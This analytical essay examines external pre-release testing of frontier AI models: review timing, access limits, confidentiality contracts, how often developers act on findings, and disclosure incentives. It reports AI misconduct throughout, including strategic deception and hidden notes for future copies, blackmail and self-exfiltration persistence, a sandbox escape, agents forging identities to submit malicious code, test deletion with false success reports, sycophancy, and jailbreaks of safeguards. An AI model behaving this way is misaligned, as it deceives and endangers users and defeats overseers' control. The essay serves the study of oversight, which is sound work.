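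A reviewer who only counted the model's remarks about being tested would have thought the problem was shrinking. AISI warned that the model might behave differently in real use, and that it might sabotage research extremely rarely or only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught. Apollo reported frequent remarks about testing and AISI reported few, but these results don't necessarily conflict, because the two used different tests and possibly different checkpoints.

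More time or white-box access might have helped Apollo, though neither would have guaranteed a clear answer. With more time, Apollo might have built scenarios that the model found harder to recognise as tests. White-box access would have let Apollo suppress the model's recognition of tests and watch for changes in its behaviour, as Anthropic's researchers did.

### When the released model is different

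Developers can give reviewers more time by starting the review earlier, but the model may then change before release. Charnock and colleagues warn that after 20 business days of further development, the version reviewers tested may be too different from the one the public gets. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2, for instance, came from a snapshot taken weeks before launch.

Checkpoints of the same model can differ considerably. Anthropic found that some checkpoints of Opus 4.6 did better on weapons-related tests and others on hacking or working independently. To assess dangerous capabilities, it combined the highest scores achieved by any checkpoint, which is a cautious way to estimate what the model can do. This method works less well for bad behaviour, because a habit that appears only in the last stage of training won't show up in earlier checkpoints.

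Reviewers who tested an early version of a model can check the final version to see whether their main findings still hold. AISI drew its conclusions about Opus 4.6 from an early snapshot and later confirmed that they appeared to hold for the released model. A second check can be shorter than the first review because the tests already exist, but it still needs a few days between the end of training and the launch.

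Brundage and colleagues point out that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it after launch. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. A new release or a serious incident would prompt a new review.

Waiting for the final checkpoint can also mean testing too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before the public can use it. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint couldn't have caught this because the trouble arose much earlier in development. The point about timing is correct, although Apollo had an interest in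 the conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper.

### Why developers limit access

By default, OpenAI gives outside assessors models that are public or ready for public release. It provides helpful-only models and confidential information only when an evaluation needs them, and under strict security.

Developers have good reasons to be cautious about what they give reviewers. A helpful-only model or a reviewer's notes on getting past the classifiers would be useful to a criminal. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design that its developer wants to keep from competitors. Evaluators often work for several developers and could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

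The testing itself can also be dangerous. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes tests in which AISI gave models internet access and disabled the developers' cyber safeguards. AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of its 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of those actions. One agent invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring.

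This is a strong argument for testing such models in a sealed environment, but a weaker one for keeping them from reviewers, because the same model could have done similar things in a test by Anthropic's own staff. Even a sealed environment can leak. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the enclosed system it ran in, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

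Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of the security risks. Reviewers could run grey-box and some white-box tests through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work on the developer's premises. Accounts could expire automatically, and logs could record what each reviewer did. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show secrets to potential buyers and to the security specialists who test their networks. For the most sensitive material, they suggest letting only part of the audit team see it on site, or having an AI system summarise it for the rest.

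Developers have already used some of these arrangements. In September 2025, as Ticong notes, Anthropic said it had given government researchers systems from several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and data from its classifiers. Such access therefore seems possible in principle, though a government institute can probably protect secrets better than a small nonprofit.

The shortage of staff time is harder to address, because much of the work falls in the busy weeks before a launch. Anthropic's own evaluators were so short of time with Opus 4.6 that they used the model to debug the systems testing it. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms, to save time on negotiation, and one staff member to coordinate each review. But they admit that their proposed security measures would also take staff time, and some tools for protecting secrets are still too slow for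 large computations.

If the launch date can't move, a developer can partly compensate for the short review time by giving reviewers deeper access. Log-probabilities reduce the number of runs a reviewer needs, and the developer's own results help the reviewer decide where to look. But neither gives a reviewer enough time to invent a new kind of test, which Apollo thought Opus 4.6 required.

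## How criticism changes a model, and how often it does not

Only the developer can change an unreleased model, its safeguards or its launch date, so a reviewer who finds a fault depends on the developer's staff to confirm it, decide how serious it is, choose a remedy and check that the remedy worked. The staff may drop the criticism at any of these steps, and the reviewer may never find out why.

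### From a report to a retest

In a hypothetical case, a business customer notices two weeks before a launch that when a coding model can't fix a bug, it sometimes deletes the test that exposed the bug and reports success. The customer saw this in 4 of 200 attempts. A useful report would include the transcripts, the instructions and tools the model had, and the checkpoint the customer was using, because an engineer can do little with the complaint that "the model cheats".

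The developer then tries to reproduce the fault. Suppose its engineers make 50 attempts and never see a deleted test. If the fault occurs in 2% of attempts, they had about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of never seeing it, so they shouldn't conclude that the customer was mistaken. They would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Differences in set-up can also hide a fault. Many early evaluations treated a model like a chatbot answering a user, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). A coding agent takes many steps and uses tools, so it may behave differently if the developer gives it other tools or stops it sooner.

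The developer then judges how serious the fault is by considering how often it appears, how much harm it could do, and whether the user would notice. For a security flaw, it also has to estimate how much skill an attacker would need. Initial assessments can be wrong. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that year and initially thought no attacker could exploit them. On further analysis, CAISI combined them with another weakness, and the resulting attack worked about half the time.

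The developer's own rules also determine which faults can stop a launch. In the spring of 2025, the safety tests that could block a release at OpenAI dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company used its tests for deception and hallucination (inventing facts) more to track progress. Under those rules, a model that lied about passing its tests would probably have been harder to hold back than one that gave advice on weapons.

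After a fix, the developer should repeat the test on a later checkpoint. If the model deleted no tests in about 150 attempts, the original 2% rate would look unlikely. Showing with similar confidence that the rate had fallen below 0.2% would take about 1,500 attempts without a deletion. Confirming a repair can therefore take more work than finding the fault, and that work comes just before launch.

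The developer should also include tasks that the reviewer didn't report, because a model trained on the customer's transcripts may learn to leave those tests alone and still delete tests in other projects. The developer should rerun its other evaluations too, since a model that has become very cautious about deleting files may refuse to delete them when the user asks.

### Which repairs fit before a launch

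Some remedies take hours or days. The developer can rewrite the system prompt, correct a bug in the software around the model, or add a filter. For the coding model, the developer could add an instruction never to delete a test without asking, or have the coding tool request the user's permission first. These measures don't change the model's underlying tendency, so a customer who connects to the model directly with a different system prompt may lose the protection without knowing it.

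The developer can also warn users, which takes little work but only helps people who read the warning. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, launched in May 2025, Anthropic advised users to be careful about giving the model instructions such as "take initiative" in situations that might look ethically questionable. In tests where users seemed to be doing something seriously wrong, the model had sometimes locked them out of systems or emailed journalists and the police. Anthropic pointed out that the model could do this on incomplete or misleading evidence.

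Changing the model's own behaviour usually takes further training. OpenAI says it usually fine-tunes a model on examples of ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, including whether the answer is correct and whether users like it. In the invented case, engineers might discover that training had rewarded the model whenever all the remaining tests passed. They would then have to correct the reward, retrain the model and repeat the evaluations.

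A classifier is quicker to retrain because it is separate from the model. The developer can train it to recognise a new kind of attack without changing how the model answers everyone else.

Apollo Research points out that, until recently, outside reviewers often tested the final checkpoint shortly before release. If they found a fault that only more training could fix, the developer had to delay the launch or release the model with the fault.

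### Changes to the model

Anthropic had more time with Claude Opus 4 because it hired Apollo to test an early snapshot. Apollo looked for sabotage and deception, and found that the snapshot used strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. In some tests the model fabricated legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. When questioned afterwards, it sometimes persisted in the deception.

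Apollo didn't think the model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe in this way, but it still advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, even inside the company. An outside reviewer can hardly give more severe advice, and Anthropic published it in the system card.

Anthropic's researchers had already seen much of the same behaviour, and thought it happened mainly because the snapshot obeyed harmful system prompts too readily. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and it never used a typical prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant. A model that obeyed such instructions too literally would do badly in these tests even if it had no hidden aims. Anthropic also doubted how much it could learn from tests with artificial details, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.", but it still found the increase in this behaviour over its previous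 model highly concerning.

The model was excessively obedient partly because Anthropic had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of its training. Anthropic restored the data and made several rounds of other changes, then judged the problem "largely mitigated" and the model about as cautious as earlier ones.

It is unclear how much of this was due to Apollo. Anthropic knew about the problem from its own tests and might have made the same repairs anyway, though Apollo's findings independently confirmed that the problem was serious. In a later report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) said that early alignment tests had influenced the model's training mainly at a high level, for example in how much Anthropic trained it against harmful behaviour and how far that training stressed sensitivity to system prompts.

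Developers have good reason to use test results in this broad way, because success in a test scenario shows much less if the model was trained on that scenario. Anthropic did try an experiment in which it used its automated behaviour-testing tool to create a few dozen training prompts. It saw no appreciable change in the model and considered the experiment too small to spoil later tests.

Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the finished model, and its staff couldn't rerun those tests themselves because Apollo hadn't shared the full details. Keeping the details secret protects a test from being used in training, but it means the reviewer has to retest the model to check a fix. Anthropic instead used similar scenarios of its own, and believed that the final model behaved roughly like other released models.

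That evidence is fairly good on the model's obedience to harmful instructions but weaker on the deception that worried Apollo. Anthropic's tests found that extreme attempts at self-preservation, such as blackmail in contrived situations, were rare in the final model but still more common than in its predecessors.

Anthropic's own staff found another fault, which the company ran out of time to repair. If the model believed it had already begun to escape from Anthropic's servers, it would generally carry on. Ordinary training had done little to discourage this, and Anthropic added a targeted remedy only very late, so the behaviour largely remained. The company still released the model, judging the danger low because its security could stop a real attempt and the model rarely started one.

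Customers who tried Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 looked for faults in the few days they had. By the end of the first day, staff at bolt.new had a shared document of test apps and specific observations, and an engineer at Lovable described a race to find the new model's "rough edges". Anthropic says that not all the feedback was glowing, but its marketing article doesn't mention any fault that the company fixed as a result.

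With so little time, a new round of training would have been difficult. If the feedback did shape the released model, it may have helped Anthropic choose between checkpoints or adjust the system prompt, though this is a guess. A single example of a fault before and after it was fixed would have been better evidence than all the praise.

### Changes to the safeguards

The clearest repairs on record concern safeguards and product security. After CAISI showed that its attack on ChatGPT Agent worked, OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Early access had helped CAISI understand the product's design, but it didn't prevent the flaws from reaching users, because CAISI found them after release.

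From May 2025, AISI tested prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse for ChatGPT Agent, released in July, and GPT-5, released in August. The two teams met about once a week. AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI tried again. In response to AISI's findings, OpenAI also built special configurations for the next tests.

AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's engineering, to some by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by giving its classifiers extra training. AISI's testers looked especially for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past the safeguards on many different forbidden requests.

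According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques, and the attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before they succeeded. The difficulty of finding the next flaw is a better measure of improvement than the number of flaws repaired.

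Anthropic had a similar arrangement, in which CAISI and AISI tested several versions of its classifiers. At critical times the teams were in contact every day. Anthropic patched some weaknesses one at a time. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) also describes an attack that revealed a whole class of weaknesses in the design of the safeguards, which led Anthropic to restructure them. Patching a single example would have been faster, but an attacker could have looked for another weakness of the same kind.

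Most of these details come from the two developers, which published their accounts on the same day. The government bodies have backed those accounts in general terms. NIST (2025), the agency that houses CAISI, said that the companies' posts described concrete security improvements that resulted from CAISI's work. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also referred readers to the companies' accounts. These endorsements make it unlikely that the developers invented the repairs, but neither body's endorsement separately measures how well the repairs worked.

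The exchange seems to have continued. Xander Davies, who leads the red team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), told a reporter that companies try to fix what his team finds and then "report something back to us". The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports that the team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its testers have found vulnerabilities in every system they have examined. Repairs can make an attack slower and easier to detect without making it impossible.

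Developers can probably act more easily on criticism of safeguards than on criticism of a model's character. A successful attack proves that the weakness exists, and the developer and the reviewer agree that it is a failure. The fix is often outside the model, so engineers can apply it quickly and the reviewer can then repeat the attack. By contrast, when Apollo reported deception in Opus 4, Anthropic had to work out how much of it was due to the artificial tests and then change the model's training.

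### Changes to the tests

A reviewer's advice can also improve the evidence for releasing a model but leave the model unchanged. This happened with gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI tried to make dangerous by retraining it. The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They received an early draft of the research paper and unpublished details of the training data, and questioned the researchers for an hour.

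OpenAI set narrow terms for the review. According to METR (2025), a recommendation had to bear on catastrophic risk, be possible to carry out within 14 business days with obtainable data, and concern either further tests or better elicitation (drawing out everything a model can do). An earlier version of the terms had also allowed suggestions about ways to reduce the danger. OpenAI didn't ask METR whether to release the weights.

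OpenAI says in the gpt-oss model card that it acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 that they had marked as highly urgent. OpenAI had restricted the reviewers to advice that it could follow quickly, so these figures don't show how it would respond to more demanding requests.

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which the model has to find what is wrong with a laboratory procedure. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten the expert benchmark in the other three biology tests. A mistake in ProtocolQA could therefore have affected whether OpenAI classified a model as highly capable in biology, a classification that would have triggered stricter precautions.

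OpenAI made several changes in response:

- It added more examples of faulty laboratory procedures to the training that was meant to make the model dangerous.
- It created a similar test from unpublished procedures, so that the model couldn't have seen the answers during its original training.
- It reported refusals separately from failures.
- It showed how the scores rose when the model had more attempts.

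These changes made it harder to miss a dangerous ability. After the review, OpenAI still concluded that gpt-oss fell below its "High" threshold in biology and cybersecurity. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the reviewers' advice came close to changing that conclusion.

OpenAI also explained why it had rejected three of the urgent recommendations. One was to apply best-of-N, which keeps the best of several attempts, to all the evaluations. OpenAI had tried it on some and expected little further gain. Another was to drop ProtocolQA because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that dropping it would leave a major gap. The third was to add a comparison with closed models to show how much refusals lowered those models' scores. OpenAI thought this would show little because those models rarely refused the harmless substitute tasks it used.

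The reasons are at least specific enough to argue with. But OpenAI did not adopt 11 recommendations, and the model card explains why for only the three urgent ones. METR says OpenAI gave it reasons for rejecting its advice, so the reviewers learned more than the public did.

METR's count is slightly less favourable to OpenAI. METR made 17 of the recommendations and understood OpenAI to have adopted nine, but listed only eight as implemented. The totals for urgent recommendations don't match either. METR marked six of its recommendations as urgent, and the other reviewers made only five recommendations in all, so at most 11 could have been urgent, but OpenAI counted 12. Perhaps OpenAI split or combined some recommendations. The difference is small, but it shows why an adoption rate means little without a list of the recommendations.

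METR and OpenAI disagreed mainly about what counts as a dangerous result. METR had asked OpenAI to state clearly which scores would put a model in the "High" category. OpenAI first answered that it used a "holistic process" combining test results with other evidence. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't reveal them or explain how it had chosen them. METR therefore counted this urgent recommendation as only partly addressed.

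This gap weakens the rest of the exercise. Better tests produce a more accurate score, but readers can't use the score to check OpenAI's conclusion unless they know the threshold. METR was fair to credit OpenAI for the improvements but not on this point.

### When users like a faulty model

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 despite a warning. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

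Most of the people who gave the warning were insiders. OpenAI had its own experienced model designers talk to each new version, a practice it called "vibe checks". It brought in outside red teamers for frontier models and risky new products, but this was one of a series of updates to an existing model. The case is therefore mainly evidence of how a developer weighs qualitative criticism, whether from inside or outside.

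Some testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. The results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. OpenAI decided that these results outweighed the testers' unease.

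Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, notes that odd models are common during development and that working out what is wrong with one can be very hard. Developers look at something like hundreds of signals before a release. A manager who blocked every update that made someone uneasy would block many good ones.

OpenAI gave too much weight to favourable user data. It had trained the model with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests used the same kind of ratings. Flattery could raise the ratings in both, so the A/B tests were a poor check on the flattery that the training had encouraged. OpenAI later acknowledged that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem.

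Suppose, for illustration, that one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of faulty updates and 15% of sound ones. If testers feel uneasy about an update, the estimated chance that it is faulty should then rise from 10% to about 31%.

If users approve of 90% of sound updates and only 30% of faulty ones, a favourable A/B test brings the chance that the update is faulty back down from 31% to about 13%. But if the fault is flattery, users may approve of faulty updates just as often as sound ones, and then the chance stays at 31% however large the test is. OpenAI seems to have read its result as though it were in the first situation, when it was closer to the second.

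Willison (2025), the programmer who later had early access to GPT-5, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' vibe checks. That is fair, but the testers would have been harder to overrule if they had named the fault. A few transcripts of the model praising a bad plan would have given OpenAI something to reproduce and measure.

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Staff changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm while they prepared a more complete fix. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems.

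OpenAI then promised to change how it approves updates by adding tests for sycophancy, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and considering blocking a launch over faults such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality. Most importantly for the testers, it committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try certain models before release and give direct feedback.

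OpenAI deserves credit for describing its mistake in detail. A stricter rule will matter only if managers apply it when a popular update is ready and the objections are vague. The best evidence that they do would be a later case in which testers' objections led OpenAI to hold back a model that users liked.

### How often developers document a response

Developers choose which success stories to publish, so individual cases can't show how often criticism leads to change. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler tried to measure this in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, then picked out the separate findings and narrowed them down.

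| Group | Number | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 | Distinct findings about frontier models in the 449 reports |
| Adverse findings | 211 | Empirical findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own public safety frameworks |
| Significant-risk findings | 179 | Findings that met risk criteria the researchers had set in advance |
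| With a documented response | 25 | The company publicly described a specific, proportionate remedy and linked it to the finding |
| Without one | 154 | The researchers found no such public response |

The last group makes up 86.0% of the significant-risk findings. A response had to be a specific remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, rather than a general promise to improve safety. The company had to document the remedy publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding.

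This is a demanding definition. OpenAI's repair of ChatGPT Agent fits it well, because OpenAI described the problem, reported a fix and credited CAISI. Anthropic's changes to Claude Opus 4 are harder to classify. The company reported them publicly, but it also said that its own staff had seen most of what Apollo saw, so a strict reader might not attribute the changes to Apollo. A warning to users or an improved test might not count either, even if it was a sensible reaction.

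A developer may have acted on a criticism even if it did not document a response. It may repair a flaw quietly because describing it would help attackers look for similar ones. It may have found the flaw before the outside reviewer did, or retired the model. It may also have changed the training for several reasons at once and be unable to say which finding was responsible.

Let *u* be the share of the 154 findings that companies acted on without documenting it in the required way. The true response rate would then be:

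0.14 + 0.86 × *u*

If companies ignored all 154 undocumented findings, the rate would be 14%. If they acted on half of them, it would be 57%. The rate would reach 90% only if they acted on about 88% of them. There isn't enough data to tell which of these rates is closest to the truth.

The lack of public reports is still some evidence that developers often fail to act on criticism. They have a commercial reason to publicise fixes, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in September 2025, and they can usually say that they have fixed a flaw without explaining how to exploit it. If they had acted on nearly everything, there would probably be more than 25 documented cases. The Belfer Center researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence of developers consistently responding in a way that others can verify.

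A documented response doesn't prove that a fix worked, either. Anthropic published a detailed account of its changes to Opus 4 but had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. The 14% figure is best read as a minimum for responses, and the share of successful fixes could be lower.

The figure also covers outside evaluations of every kind, including those done after a model's release. Some of these evaluators may have had no contact with the developer. Invited reviewers who can speak to the developer's engineers before launch may have a better chance of being heard, but many of their findings stay private and could never have entered the sample. The 86% is therefore not an estimate of how often developers ignore criticism before release.

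Governments, too, responded to few of the findings. The researchers found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or about 19%, and only one case involved binding action. In the other cases, a developer could have ignored the finding without breaking any new rule.

The researchers compared AI evaluation with oversight in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for responding to a finding, repairing the fault, verifying the repair and following it up. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) also proposes that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. If these reports included the recommendations and the developer's replies, readers could judge whether the replies were adequate. OpenAI's appendix on gpt-oss is a small, incomplete example of such a record. A fuller one would take more work to prepare and could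 expose unrepaired weaknesses, so some details might have to wait until after the retest.

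## Who decides what the public learns

The public can see a record of reviewers' recommendations and developers' replies only if somebody is free to publish it. Reviewers who test an unreleased model usually aren't, because they have signed a contract that makes much of what they find confidential and may also let the developer decide whether their report is published.

### What OpenAI's contracts allow

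In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside reviewers at the end of its post on external testing. The excerpts seem to come from at least two agreements, because some clauses call the reviewer a "Supplier" and others a "Researcher". OpenAI describes them as illustrative, so a given reviewer's contract may differ.

OpenAI's supplier terms let reviewers use their work for research, teaching and academic publication, on three conditions. The use can't be commercial. It can't reveal OpenAI's confidential information without its prior written consent. And reviewers must submit the text to OpenAI and get written approval before publishing or disclosing anything, even if the text contains no confidential information.

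Confidential information includes OpenAI's unreleased models, everything those models produce, and any work the reviewer creates or discovers by using them. If an unreleased model writes a false progress report during a test, both the report and the reviewer's count of how often this happened are confidential. A broader clause covers what the reviewer learns about OpenAI's business and technology, all work done under the contract, and the contract's terms, so a reviewer who thought the terms were unfair couldn't have published them.

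The reviewer can still discuss information that was already public, that they can show they already had, or that they got legitimately from someone else. They should therefore be able to describe a test they built before the contract began, even if they can't disclose its results.

OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check factual accuracy. Those are sensible purposes, but the published clauses don't restrict OpenAI to them. They also set no deadline for its answer, don't require it to give reasons, and offer no appeal. Under these clauses, OpenAI could refuse a report because it was embarrassing, or approve it after interest in the model had faded.

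OpenAI names three reports that reviewers published after it checked and approved them: METR's on GPT-5, Apollo Research's on the earlier model o1, and one on GPT-5 by the security company Irregular. But readers can't tell from this list how many reports OpenAI refused, or how much reviewers toned down their drafts because they expected an objection.

### What changes once the model is public

Under the supplier terms, whether a model counts as unreleased depends on the date the reviewer proposes to publish, so a result that was confidential during testing may stop being confidential at launch. However, the definition of an unreleased model includes "versions and snapshots", and reviewers often test a checkpoint that the public never gets. On the most natural reading, results from that checkpoint stay confidential after launch, as do results from a helpful-only model, which OpenAI does not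 intend to release.

Suppose a reviewer tests a checkpoint in July and finds that it lies about having finished its work in 30 of 1,000 tasks. OpenAI trains the model further and releases it in August. The reviewer repeats the test on the public version and finds that it lies in 10 of 1,000 tasks.

Under the researcher terms, the duty of confidentiality doesn't cover non-commercial research on the public version, so the reviewer can publish the August figure without asking OpenAI, but still needs its written approval to publish the July figure. Under the supplier terms, the reviewer needs approval to publish either figure if it was produced as part of the work for OpenAI.

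The public might therefore learn that the released model lies in 1% of these tasks, but not that the rate had been 3% a month earlier. That comparison is the best evidence of whether the criticism helped. OpenAI would probably approve this one willingly, since it shows an improvement. It would have less reason to approve a comparison showing that the rate had stayed at 3% after a clear warning.

The researcher terms also end confidentiality two years after OpenAI discloses the information, unless it is a trade secret. Publication that late would help historians but not many users, because most findings would concern a model that few people still used. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 in under a year and a half.

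A researcher can also disclose information when a law or court order requires it, but must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. None of the published clauses makes an exception for a reviewer who has found something dangerous and wants to warn people.

### Who pays the reviewer

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation in money, free use of its models, or both. Some decline on principle. OpenAI says that no compensation depends on the results.

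This removes the crudest way of buying a good review, but the reviewer may still hope for more work. Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm earns $200,000 per review and thinks a harsh report would reduce its chance of getting the next contract from 90% to 60%. The harsh report then costs the firm an average of $60,000 in future fees, even if OpenAI pays the full fee for it. Any firm that depends on repeat business has some version of this problem.

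METR is funded by donations, which it can't accept from employees of frontier developers. It doesn't seem short of money, since METR's *Updates* reported commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it does accept a significant amount of free model use from developers, for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. Relying on donations protects METR's income, but a developer can still refuse access to an unreleased model, even if METR offers to pay.

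### A report that companies couldn't veto

METR used to accept approval clauses for some of its work, but it negotiated better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their secrets METR could reveal, and METR wrote a public report that none of them had the right to approve.

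In the public *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR's evaluators judged that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down. A company might well have wanted to block that conclusion. The assessment also wasn't tied to a model launch, so METR had no launch date to wait for.

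Each company could still influence the report by removing or anonymising private information about itself. METR told readers about a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, which it admits was a subjective judgement. It says companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it didn't mark these removals individually.

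METR also sent the companies a draft one week before publication. It didn't ask for their permission to publish, but it made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments.

The most important concession was that a company could leave silently at any point before it approved the release of any of its private information. METR wrote the private reports before this approval, so a company could apparently read what METR thought of it and then withdraw without the public knowing it had taken part. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether others started and left.

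METR is unusually frank about why it accepted this. Its work depends on good relations with developers, which influenced the design of the pilot and many smaller decisions. It challenged relatively few redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could neither solidly defend nor connect closely to its main assessment. Leaving out weak claims is normally good practice, but METR lists this among the effects of needing the companies' cooperation, so it might have been less strict with an equally weak claim that flattered them.

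METR stands by its conclusions, and the terms were clearly better than an approval clause. But under those terms, the public report covered only companies that were willing to stay until the end.

### What silence reveals

If a developer publishes no outside review of a model, readers might suspect that a review went badly. Economists have studied when this suspicion is justified. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that, under certain conditions, a seller can't gain by hiding bad news.

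Suppose a number between 0 and 1 measures a model's quality, with every value equally likely. An outside reviewer has found the true number. The developer can publish it or say nothing, but can't lie about it, and everyone knows that the review took place.

If readers took silence to mean average quality, they would estimate a silent developer's result at 0.5, and every developer with a result above 0.5 would publish. Readers would then realise that the silent developers were all below 0.5 and lower their estimate to 0.25, so developers with results between 0.25 and 0.5 would gain by publishing too. The same reasoning repeats at 0.125 and below, until only a developer with the worst possible result has nothing to gain by publishing. On this argument, nobody needs to force developers to publish, because readers assume the worst about any who don't.

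Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that the argument weakens when outsiders don't know whether the seller has any information to hide. A silent developer may have had a bad review or no review, and readers can't tell which.

Let *r* be the chance that a review took place, and suppose developers hide results below some threshold *x*. A developer can then be silent for either of two reasons. With probability 1 − *r* there was no review, and the average quality of these models is 0.5. With probability *r* × *x* there was a review but the result was below the threshold, and the average quality of these models is *x*/2. Readers who see silence should therefore estimate the quality as:

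[(1 − *r*)/2 + *r* × *x*²/2] ÷ [(1 − *r*) + *r* × *x*]

A developer whose result is exactly *x* must be equally well off publishing or staying silent, since otherwise the threshold would be somewhere else. The estimate above must therefore equal *x*. Multiplying out gives:

*r* × *x*²/2 + (1 − *r*) × *x* − (1 − *r*)/2 = 0

If the chance of a review is 0.5, this simplifies to *x*² + 2*x* − 1 = 0, so *x* is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Developers publish results above 0.41 and hide the rest. For any *r*, the solution is:

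*x* = √(1 − *r*) ÷ (1 + √(1 − *r*))

As *r* approaches 1, the square root and *x* both approach 0, so developers have to publish almost everything, as in the original argument.

| Chance that a review took place | Developers hide results below | Chance that a developer is silent | Chance that a silent developer is hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
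| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When the chance of a review is 50%, silence is only mildly bad news, because most silent developers had no review. A developer with a terrible result of 0.05 can stay silent too, and readers, unable to tell it from the unreviewed developers, will estimate its model at 0.41. Readers also give the unreviewed models 0.41, which underestimates them, since they are worth 0.5 on average. The published reviews are each true but misleading as a group, because they average 0.71 while the average model is worth 0.5.

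The people who run these reviews have good reasons to hide whether one is taking place. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and tells only the researchers directly involved which developer made it. In its confidentiality policy, METR warns staff not to confirm even that they lack access to a model, because this would help an outsider work out which models they can access. These rules protect developers' launch plans. If they still applied after launch, they would also keep readers in the position Dye described.

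California's SB 53 gives large developers less control over what the public learns, because it requires them to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The public can then tell a developer that had a review but says little about its findings from one that had no review.

The model leaves out some innocent reasons for silence. Publishing may reveal a trade secret or take up staff time. If everyone knows a review took place, but publishing is as bad for the developer as losing 0.1 in quality, the developer will stay silent about results below 0.2. Readers may also be less suspicious than those in the model. If they treat silence as neutral and estimate 0.5, developers can hide every result below average. I suspect this is closer to what happens, because few people who use a chatbot check who reviewed it.

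### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A developer can also hide bad news by removing or correcting the worst parts of a review before it is published. METR has dealt with both problems in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In these reports, Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is low, and METR judges that argument.

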